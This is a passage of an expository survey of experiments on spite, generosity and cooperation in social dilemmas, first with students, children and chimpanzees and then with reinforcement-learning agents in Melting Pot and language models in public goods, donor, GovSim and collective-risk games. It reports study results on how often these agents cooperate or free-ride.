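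Individual records are sometimes easier to interpret. One student in Shanghai invested exactly 1 unit in each of the ten high-return rounds and nothing in any of the ten low-return rounds. Random errors are unlikely to be so regular, and the choices fit a player who wants to stay ahead. Another student in the same group invested nothing for five high-return rounds, then switched to 10 units and kept investing all 10 in every low-return round. This looks more like someone who had learned that investing was profitable and didn't notice when that changed, although generosity would also explain the later rounds.

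In a questionnaire after the Chinese experiment, more than half of the students said they had realized they could beat the others by investing less, but had wanted to earn as much as possible.

### The same game in four countries

Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, tested whether spite was particular to Japan. They ran the same design in Osaka, Amsterdam, Barcelona and Arizona, with groups of four and computerized instructions. In every round, each student divided 9 tokens between a private and a public account ten times, once for each of ten different payoffs. The throw of a ten-sided die then determined which division counted. The experimenters could therefore see how the same person behaved both when contributing paid best and when keeping the tokens did.

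In the main sessions, with 192 students, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 4 in the most favorable situation and about 0.2 in the least favorable. Contributing was the most profitable choice in two of the ten situations. In another six, contributing lowered the contributor's own earnings but raised the group's total.

| Share of tokens | Kept when contributing paid best | Contributed when keeping paid best |
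|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| Netherlands | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| Spain | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| United States | 13.3% | 22.6% |
| All four countries | 8.4% | 22.2% |

American students kept slightly more than Japanese students when contributing paid best. None of the differences between countries was statistically significant after Brandts and colleagues controlled for age, gender and field of study. With only 12 groups from each country, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The students' fields also differed widely, with 90 percent of those in Barcelona studying economics, compared with 2 percent in Osaka. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that any one country is especially spiteful.

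Brandts and colleagues designed extra sessions with 48 students in Japan and the Netherlands to separate errors from motives. In the Japanese version, a public token paid 20 yen to each group member, and a private token paid its owner between 2 and 38 yen. Misplacing a token therefore cost a player 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 yen, whether contributing or keeping it would have paid more. If errors depend only on what they cost, players should misplace the same share of tokens in both cases.

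Students kept 8.9 percent of their tokens when contributing paid best, but contributed 36 percent when keeping paid best. If errors are equally common in both directions, error could explain at most about 9 of those 36 points, or a quarter of the contributions, well below the half that Andreoni, and also Houser and Kurzban, attributed to confusion in their standard games. Spite could account for at most the 8.9 percent of tokens withheld when contributing paid best, and only if none were withheld by mistake.

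The students in Osaka kept about 9 percent in the extra sessions and 11 percent in the main ones, far less than the 25 to 42 percent in Tsukuba. Part of the reason may be how each experiment presented the choice. Students in Osaka saw all ten payoffs side by side and could easily see where contributing paid more. If people in Tsukuba had held back mainly out of spite, a clearer presentation shouldn't have reduced the amount kept by so much. But the Osaka experiment also had smaller groups, took place at a different university, and didn't show the group's total on a blackboard, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of presentation.

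Studies elsewhere also disagree. Saijo and colleagues report that Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman found no spite when they ran the Tsukuba design with Canadians in 2001, but that Cason, Saijo and Yamato found Japanese students more spiteful than Americans in a more complicated two-stage game in 2002. Some players in these experiments probably gave up money to stay ahead, but it is much less certain how many.

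### Raising somebody else's pay for free

*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, by Charness and Rabin, includes experiments in which people's own pay did not depend on what they chose, unlike the spite dilemma, where a player who holds back gives up money. In one, 26 people at the University of California, Berkeley, decided whether a stranger would get $4 or $7.50, with $4 for themselves either way. Eight of them (31 percent) chose $4 for the stranger.

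Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here than in a public goods game. The chooser had only two options and could compare the four numbers directly, and the experimenters wrote the outcomes on a blackboard before anyone decided. Some people may still have picked at random, since neither option paid them more.

Charness and Rabin describe such choices with a model in which people care about a weighted average of their own pay and the other person's. When the other person is ahead and nobody has behaved badly, the chooser's satisfaction is

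(1 − σ) × own pay + σ × other's pay

where σ is the weight on the other person's pay. In the free choice, helping changes satisfaction from 4 to 4 + 3.5σ. A person with any positive weight, however small, should therefore help, and a person with any negative weight should refuse. Once helping or refusing costs the chooser money, the weight has to be larger in one direction or the other to make a difference.

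| Choice at Berkeley (other person's pay, chooser's pay) | The chooser helps if σ is above | Share who declined to help |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 and $4, or $4 and $4 | 0 | 31% of 26 |
| $7.50 and $3.75, or $4 and $4 | 0.07 | 50% of 32 |
| $8 and $2, or nothing for either | −0.33 | 0% of 36 |

When helping cost the chooser 25 cents, refusals rose from 31 to 50 percent, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. In the bottom row, refusing would have cost the chooser $2, and nobody refused, even though helping left the other person far ahead. The people who refused when helping was free apparently had a weak preference that most of them would probably not have paid much to satisfy.

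A person could choose $4 each because they dislike unequal pay or because they don't want to earn less than the other player. This game can't separate the two motives.

How the other person has behaved matters too. In Barcelona, Charness and Rabin let the other player move first and asked choosers what they would do if that player left the choice to them. The chooser would get 400 units either way and could give the other player either 400 or 750. The game had two versions, which differed only in what the other player gave up by letting the chooser decide.

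In one version, the other player had passed up 750 for themselves and nothing for the chooser, and only 2 of 36 choosers declined to raise that player's pay. In the second version, the other player had turned down 550 each, reducing the chooser's pay by 150 in the hope of getting 750, and 12 of 36 choosers declined. The choosers had the same options and the same cost of helping in both versions, so a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain the increase. They seem to have withheld a free benefit from someone who had treated them badly.

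Two similar games at Berkeley more directly rule out a taste for equality as the reason for declining to raise the other player's pay. In these games, raising it would have made the two players' pay equal, and declining left the other player with less. About a third of choosers still declined (11 of 32 in one game and 9 of 26 in the other), after a first move that had cost them several dollars.

In another Barcelona game, 24 people divided money between two others while their own pay stayed fixed at an amount they didn't yet know. Of these, 54 percent preferred giving 750 units to one person and 375 to the other over giving 400 to each. In a separate group of 22, only 18 percent preferred giving 1,200 to one person and nothing to the other over giving 400 to each, although it raised the total from 800 to 1,200. So even people with nothing to gain or lose may turn down a larger total if it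 leaves someone with less.

### Free giving by chimpanzees and children

In *Chimpanzees Are Indifferent to the Welfare of Unrelated Group Members*, Silk and colleagues (2005) gave chimpanzees a still simpler choice. Each animal could choose food for itself alone, or the same food plus an equal portion for a chimpanzee in a facing enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when a partner was there than when the facing enclosure was empty. This control matters because a chimpanzee might reach for the option with more food in sight without thinking of anyone else.

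Horner and colleagues (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Spontaneous Prosocial Choice by Chimpanzees*. Their chimpanzees chose between a token that brought food for themselves and a partner and a token of another color that brought food only for themselves, and they preferred the token that fed both. The two procedures make different demands on attention and understanding, so a negative result in either could mean that the animals didn't care about their partner or that they didn't understand how their choice affected it.

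Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in Young Children*, used two games to separate generosity from a preference for equality in 229 Swiss children aged three to eight. The child making the choice always got one sweet and decided how many another child got: one or none in the first game, and one or two in the second. A child who simply wanted the other to have more would choose the larger number in both games. Most of the seven- and eight-year-olds instead chose one sweet each in both, withholding a free sweet in the second game that would have put the other child ahead.

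## Melting Pot: social dilemmas for trained agents

People in laboratory games cooperate by writing down a number or pressing a key. AI researchers have turned the same dilemmas into small video games for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. These agents move around a map for hundreds of steps and have no single action for cooperating, so an observer has to judge from everything they did whether they cooperated.

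### Cooperation over many steps

Such a game is usually called a sequential social dilemma, after *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Wolfpack, one of that paper's games, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf can catch the prey alone, but then risks losing the carcass to scavengers.

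To find out which dilemma the wolves faced, the researchers trained some with a large radius and a large group bonus, which favored hunting together, and others with a small radius and a small bonus. They counted the behavior learned in the first setting as cooperation and the behavior learned in the second as defection. They then paired wolves in each combination and put the average payoffs in a two-by-two table, like the one for the donation game.

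The payoff tables for Wolfpack included the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so the players need trust more than sacrifice. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both, so a player does better to cooperate if the other defects. Cooperating in Wolfpack can therefore help or hurt a player, depending on the game's settings. The method relies on its labels, since a wolf from the generous setting counts as a cooperator even if it has only learned to chase the prey like the other wolf.

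### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) introduced Clean Up, a version of the public goods game in which players contribute by cleaning a river. Seven players earn a point for each apple they collect in a nearby orchard. The river fills with pollution at a steady rate, and the apples stop growing when it gets too dirty. Players can clean it only from close by, so somebody has to leave the apples to do it.

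A player who cleans loses no points but gives up the apples it could have collected in the meantime, and the new apples go to whoever is in the orchard when they grow. This is harsher than the laboratory game, where contributors get the same share of the pot as everyone else. The benefit of cleaning also depends on how many players are already doing it. One cleaner can't keep apples growing quickly, two are usually the most efficient number, and a third gives up apples for little gain to anyone.

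Players in the 2018 version could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. Relative to the target's loss, the punisher lost far less than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Later versions replaced the fine with a beam that removes a player from the game for 50 steps.

In Commons Harvest, players cooperate by showing restraint rather than by doing work. In the open version, each of the sixteen players earns a point for every apple they eat, and an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby.

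| Apples left within a radius of two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0% | Never |

A game lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch with a single apple left will barely recover before the end. A player alone on the map would have no reason to take that apple until the last moments. With fifteen others around, a player who leaves it may only lose it to someone else. The laboratory counterpart is the common-pool resource game, in which people draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery. The regrowth rule comes from laboratory experiments that Janssen and colleagues published in 2010, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) adapted it for trained agents.

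### How Melting Pot tests agents

Agents that have learned together may cooperate only with each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, therefore tested agents with partners they had never met. Melting Pot is a collection of games, including Clean Up and Commons Harvest, as well as purely competitive games and games in which all players share a goal.

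Each game has a substrate, meaning the map and its rules, and researchers may train their agents on it for as long as they like. The agents being tested are called the focal population. A scenario puts some of them, without further training, on the same substrate with unfamiliar players, called the background population. The 2021 collection had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

The background players are bots with known behavior. Leibo and colleagues trained them to bring about particular events, such as cleaning, and then linked these behaviors with simple scripts. One bot in Clean Up cleans only if others do, like the conditional cooperators Fischbacher and colleagues found among their student participants. The focal agents are in the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. In a "universalization" test, copies of one agent fill every player slot, which shows what would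 happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The basic measure is the average reward of the focal players:

focal return = (sum of the focal players' rewards) ÷ (number of focal players)

Leibo and colleagues then put each return on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (return − lowest return) ÷ (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest scores are taken from all the agents compared in that scenario, including one that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario to maximize its own reward. The random agent is meant to mark the bottom of the scale and the exploiter the top, but they don't always do so.

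In one Clean Up scenario, four focal players share the map with three bots that eat apples and never clean. The score is the focal players' average return, so if the four collected 40, 30, 20 and 10 apples, it would be 25, however many the bots ate. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Melting Pot 2.0* that all four should clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the three bots can eat them.

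No algorithm came close to that in 2021. The best agents had a return of 28.4 and the runners-up 18.7. The exploiter got nothing, because it had learned to pursue only its own reward in an environment where somebody had to clean. On the 0-to-1 scale, 28.4 becomes 1 and 18.7 becomes 0.66. But the best agents had earned 188.6 each with their training partners, so a score of 1 means only that everyone else did worse. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high where the exploiter does no better than a random agent, and they list this scenario as one of those cases.

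### What the agents learned

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, and trained each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions that shared their rewards during training, so an agent lost nothing by cleaning the river while others ate. The table gives the returns of the V-MPO agents when they played with their training partners.

| Reward per player | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Random actions |
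|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.0 | 188.6 | 0.1 |
| Commons Harvest, open orchard | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Commons Harvest, apples in rooms | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.3 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Cooking in a divided kitchen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Clean Up, agents trained on their own reward ended up with no apples, whichever algorithm they used. They behaved much more like the selfish player of economic theory than like the students in public goods games.

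In the open orchard, agents trained on their own reward earned about half as much as agents that moved at random. The trained agents had learned to pick apples quickly and so destroyed the patches, while the random agents missed many apples, which let the patches recover. The random agents left those apples by accident, much as Andreoni found that some students gave out of confusion.

Agents that cooperated with their training partners did not always cooperate with unfamiliar ones. The next table gives the V-MPO agents' returns in four scenarios, with the exploiter's for comparison.

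| Reward per focal player | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up with four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up with three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with seven cooperative bots | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| Stag hunt with seven bots that choose hare | 20.8 | 3.7 | 54.4 |

In Melting Pot's stag hunt, two players who both choose stag get 4 points each, a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the partner does. The agents trained on shared reward scored 25.4 points with their training partners, close to the other agents' 26.8, but did badly with partners who always chose hare. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, and so had no defense against players who didn't.

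Sharing rewards in training lowered scores across the collection, although it helped in Clean Up. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues tested agents on more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The prosocial agents, which were trained with shared rewards, again did worse on average, but they did best in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the open version of Commons Harvest.

However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperated. In the scenario with seven cooperative bots, the designers say a rational visitor should exploit them, and an agent that returned their cooperation would score lower. When the bots in Clean Up do all the cleaning, an agent scores best by staying in the orchard and eating. Melting Pot measures how much reward agents earn in many social situations, only some of which reward cooperation. The bots' own rewards are a better guide to whether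 an agent helps others. Leibo and colleagues report these rewards as a secondary measure and found that they were higher on average when the bots played with prosocial agents.

The ranking of the algorithms is weak evidence of their social skill. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but A3C, renamed ACB, came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for the change was a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. They also caution that they had not tuned the algorithms carefully.

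Some of the normalized scores are misleading too. In a game called Coins, every algorithm appeared to do well because the random agent's return was so far below zero. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

### Lack of skill or lack of a reason?

An agent may do badly in Clean Up because it never learned how to keep the river clean, or because its training gave it no reason to. The main score doesn't distinguish between these causes, which is a serious objection to using Melting Pot as a measure of cooperation. Some of the designers' comparisons help to separate the two causes.

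The most useful comparison is between agents trained on their own reward and agents trained on a shared one. In Clean Up, V-MPO agents with the same kind of network and the same amount of practice earned nothing with individual rewards and 188.6 each with a shared reward. The algorithm could evidently learn the task, so the incentive must have been the main obstacle. In Cooking, where players stood on either side of a counter and needed each other to finish a dish, both versions earned nothing. The agents with a shared reward had no reason to hold back, so this was a failure to learn.

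The comparison is less informative when prosocial agents earn a low return, because training on a shared reward can cause this even in a task that the algorithm could otherwise learn. Under a shared reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions earned the points, and it may learn to do nothing while its partners work. This may have happened in the version of Commons Harvest with apples in rooms, where the prosocial agents earned 26.1 and the others 99.4.

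The rooms are also good evidence that agents trained on their own reward can learn to spare apples when they gain from it. A single player can guard the entrance to a room, so the apples it leaves will still be there for it to harvest later. In the rooms, the agents that had ruined the open orchard harvested six times as much. The two maps differ in other ways, though, so the change in incentives may not account for all of the increase.

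In the universalization test, where all seven players are copies of one agent, the return of the prosocial V-MPO agents in Clean Up fell from 188.6 to 13.5. The agents had probably divided the work during training, with some mostly cleaning and others mostly eating, so a group of identical agents would either spend too little time collecting apples or soon run out of them. Unwillingness to cooperate is a less likely explanation, because these agents had trained to maximize everyone's reward. The same problem can arise in scenarios with strangers, because Melting Pot draws the focal players at random from the trained group and may pick too many cleaners or too many eaters.

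The exploiter's return is supposed to show how much a capable agent could earn, but it is less useful than it should be because the exploiter's own selfishness made it fail in Clean Up and the open orchard. Leibo and colleagues suggest training exploiters that share their rewards within the group, which would give a better estimate.

### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's agents see a small image of the map around them and can't talk to one another. Smith and colleagues adapted the protocol for language models in the Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. The agents read a description of their situation and write what they say or do. Another language model, the game master, determines what happens next and describes the result.

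The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the software around it, such as the agent's memory and how it reasoned through decisions. This kept richer teams from winning with a better model.

| Setting | What the agents do | What cooperating costs an agent |
|---|---|---|
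| Reality Show | Talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt | Depends on the game |
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub | Giving up a favorite pub |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Part of the profit |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages | Wages lost during the strike |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance of two villages against raiders | The village's contribution to the alliance |

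The strike is the closest to a public goods game, because a raise benefits all the workers, including those who kept working and earning while others were on strike.

The teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. Smith and colleagues then tested them on 14 unseen scenarios with different partners, places, times and numbers of players. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Melting Pot's scale runs from the worst agent tested to the best, so scores on the two scales can't be compared. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent supplied for the contest.

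Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to those examples, in which case the low average wouldn't show a limit on what language models can do.

The final gives another reason to test agents with different partners. Five leading entries and the baseline agent played against each other, and Smith and colleagues ranked them by Elo, a rating system used in chess. The entry that had led the earlier phase came last, below the baseline, and the entry that had been fourth won. Three other ranking methods also put the winner first, but they placed the former leader fourth of six. The reversal may be partly due to chance, since only 26 Elo points had separated the top five entries before the final.

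The agents had the most trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues had labeled the scenarios before the contest began, so they couldn't choose labels to fit the results. They take the lower scores as a sign that the contest tests cooperation. But among the five settings, only Pub Coordination has the coordination label and only Reality Show has the conventions label, so low scores on those labels could reflect other difficulties in those settings.

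Researchers can train a Melting Pot agent on its own reward or on everyone's. A language model already has tendencies from its earlier training, so Smith and colleagues designed their scenarios to address its willingness to cooperate. In most of them, an agent does well only if it finds a way for others to gain too. Refusing to cooperate may help the agent at first, but it usually lowers its own score by the end.

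This makes clever selfishness an unlikely cause of a low score. An agent may have missed the chance to cooperate, failed to persuade the others, or taken an immediate gain that led to a larger loss later. Smith and colleagues found that some agents lost track of the task and others made selfish decisions, and often attributed these failures to the limitations of the underlying model. They relied on a language model to summarize the agents' behavior and rate traits such as fairness, which is weak evidence about motives. The contest also had no equivalent of Melting Pot's shared-reward training, which could have shown whether the same agents did better with a common goal. Since every team used the same small model from 2024, the average score is a poor guide to how newer models would do.

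## Social-dilemma games played by language models

Language models can also play the laboratory games without a map or a game master. A researcher writes a prompt with the rules, the results of earlier rounds and a request for a decision, and a program extracts the chosen number or option from the reply. In most of these experiments, every player is a copy of the same model, and each copy sees only its own prompt.

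*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o, the oldest, sometimes cooperated, while the eight newer models almost always defected, which is the dominant choice. But when the prompt gave a score for how similar the partner was, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. Cooperating at 100 percent isn't necessarily an error, because if the partner is certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

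### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had models play a public goods game with a way to discipline free-riders. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

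In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, which left the group's total unchanged. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, which lowered the total by 4. If all seven agents contributed everything and nobody punished, each ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

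How much an agent loses by contributing a token depends on the size of its group. If all seven agents are in one group, the contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, and loses about 0.77. In a group of two, it gets back 0.8 and loses 0.2. Under the same formula, an agent alone in its group would get back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributed.

The agents could not talk to each other. They saw their own last five rounds and a record of everyone's choices, with the names reshuffled every round so that no agent could build a reputation. The prompt didn't give them a goal, but each agent's record included its rank, and Andreoni's students contributed less when they were merely told their rank.

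Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
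| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The design comes from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Their participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end about 93 percent had chosen the group with sanctions. Llama came close to both figures. But the people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

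Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns of play. The four ordinary models contributed more as the game went on, and most of their agents joined the group with sanctions. Agents running on o1-mini left that group and stopped contributing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever the others did. Contributions from o1-preview and from o3-mini at high effort rose and fell.

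High contributions did not always lead to high earnings. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens, which should have raised their average earnings to about 47.5, but they earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains the difference, since nothing else in the rules destroys tokens.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Each of the five reasoning setups contributed less than any of the four ordinary models, but only o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort often free-rode, meaning they gave 5 tokens or fewer. The last two played only one game each because of the expense. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode. Its agents gave about half of their tokens and all chose the group with sanctions.

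The three versions of o3-mini give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. Average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although very low contributions were also most common at high effort. The rising average is evidence that longer reasoning does not by itself reduce cooperation. The gap between reasoning models and the others may come from something else in their training. The gap was found in models available in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

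The models wrote an explanation for each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations by type of argument. Appeals to cooperation appeared in 91.5 percent of contribution decisions by the models whose contributions rose, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini. One o1-mini agent wrote that without sanctions it would earn the most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a player maximizing only its own tokens in that round.

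The cooperative models' explanations are harder to interpret. In 84.5 percent of their contribution decisions, the explanation also included raising their own payoff as a goal. One Llama agent's stated reason for giving all 20 tokens was to increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each contributed token earned its giver only 0.23 from the pot, so the agent's reasoning looks like the confusion that Andreoni tried to measure in students. But rewards from other members could have made up the loss, and the agent's explanation also mentioned those rewards.

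### When contributing gets cheaper

If a model's choices depend on how much it loses by helping, it should contribute more as that loss shrinks. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) varied the multiplier r in a three-player public goods game. In each of ten rounds, an agent either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. An agent loses 1 − r/3 tokens for each token it contributes, so the loss shrinks as r rises.

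| Multiplier r | Private cost of one token | Each of the other two gets | Gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2.9 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.90 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all cooperated more at higher multipliers, which reduced an agent's loss from contributing. This held in English and in Vietnamese through most of the game. At a multiplier of 2.9, an agent that refused to contribute its 10 tokens saved only a third of a token and left each of the others with 9.67 fewer. Even when the loss from contributing was close to zero, cooperation did not become universal. Across the conditions, it began at roughly 40 to 60 percent and collapsed in the final rounds.

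Raising r both lowers the cost to the giver and increases the benefit to everyone else, so the result doesn't show which change the agents responded to. An agent that cared about the group's total would also contribute more when r is 2.9 than when it is 1.1. The experimenters also gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and selfish agents almost never contributed. The overall rates therefore reflect the assigned personalities as well as the models.

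Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found no such rise when they changed the multiplier in their own game. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens at multipliers of 1.2 and 1.6, and 18.8 at 2.5. o1-mini contributed 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4 tokens at the same three multipliers, so it gave least when contributing cost it least. The results at 1.2 and 2.5 come from single games, and Llama had little room to contribute more. In a full group of seven, the private cost of contributing one token also fell only from 0.83 to 0.64 tokens.

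### The donor game

Two experiments from 2024 shaped much of the later work. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) asked whether agents could develop norms of helping over several generations. The agents played a donor game, a one-sided version of the donation game. In each round, one agent in a pair decides how many units to give up, and the other receives twice that number.

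Twelve agents began with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient for 12 rounds. No two agents met twice, so a donor could never expect the recipient to return the favor. But donors saw what share of its units the recipient had given away in its last turn as donor, and what that earlier partner had given before, up to three steps back. They could therefore refuse agents who had refused others. Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody ever gave, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

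After each game, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and richer on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents gave less. In the best run of each model, average donations rose by about 4 percentage points per generation for Claude and fell by nearly 2 for GPT-4o.

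Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50 to 54 percent of their units on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation breaks down when initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

Allowing donors to punish recipients improved results for Claude's agents and worsened them for Gemini's. A donor could spend some units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Gemini's agents did so in 14 percent of their encounters, which made their societies much poorer, while Claude's did so in fewer than one in a thousand. Changing the benefit from 2 units to 1.5 or 3 did not qualitatively change the results for any model, which again suggests that their play did not depend closely on how much a donation benefited the recipient.

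Later studies examined the rule that the richest survive. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, describe an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved to defect when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed. Huynh and colleagues themselves calculated which of five models would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of only six, the model that contributed least relative to its partners spread most, even though it made the group fail more often.

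### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which agents cooperate by taking less from a shared resource. In one scenario, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses permanently.

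If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, and each agent can catch 120 tons over 12 months. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third catch empties the lake. A ton left in the water usually becomes two, so an agent that leaves one and later catches a fifth of the result gets back 0.4 tons, the same return as in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game. Since the game repeats, even a selfish agent may do better by catching less if the others do too.

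Piatti and colleagues also ran versions of the game set on a pasture and a polluted river, for 15 runs per model in total. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never sustained it for the full year, and most exhausted it in the first month.

Several results point to poor calculation rather than greed. When asked how much to take if acting alone, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time, and the models that did so more often also made the resource last longer in the game. But stronger models may do better at both tasks, so the correlation doesn't prove that calculation was the cause.

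Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence is based on the moral test "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave the agents the exact sustainable limit, so the improvement may come from the number rather than the moral argument. Communication also helped, since overuse among the four most successful models rose by 22 percent without it.

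Other researchers have since used the simulation, first in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and later in work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) used it to study agents that govern themselves while the resource runs out. The original survival rates are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

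### Paying when nothing is at risk

Cooperation helps somebody in all of these games, but in October 2026 Huynh and a partly different team tested whether models would also contribute when it helped nobody. In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

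The pool is never paid out, so its only use is to prevent the catastrophe. If everyone pays an equal share of 20 units, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays and the risk of catastrophe is p, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, which is 36 at a 10 percent risk and 4 at 90 percent. The average payoffs are equal at 50 percent. When the risk is zero, paying makes the player poorer and benefits no one, so neither kindness nor caution can explain paying.

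Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of catastrophe. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B contributed roughly an equal share, Grok 4.20 contributed nearly everything it had, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. At every risk above zero, from low to almost certain, all of the models except Grok contributed close to 20 units. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at 90 percent risk and none did at 10 percent.

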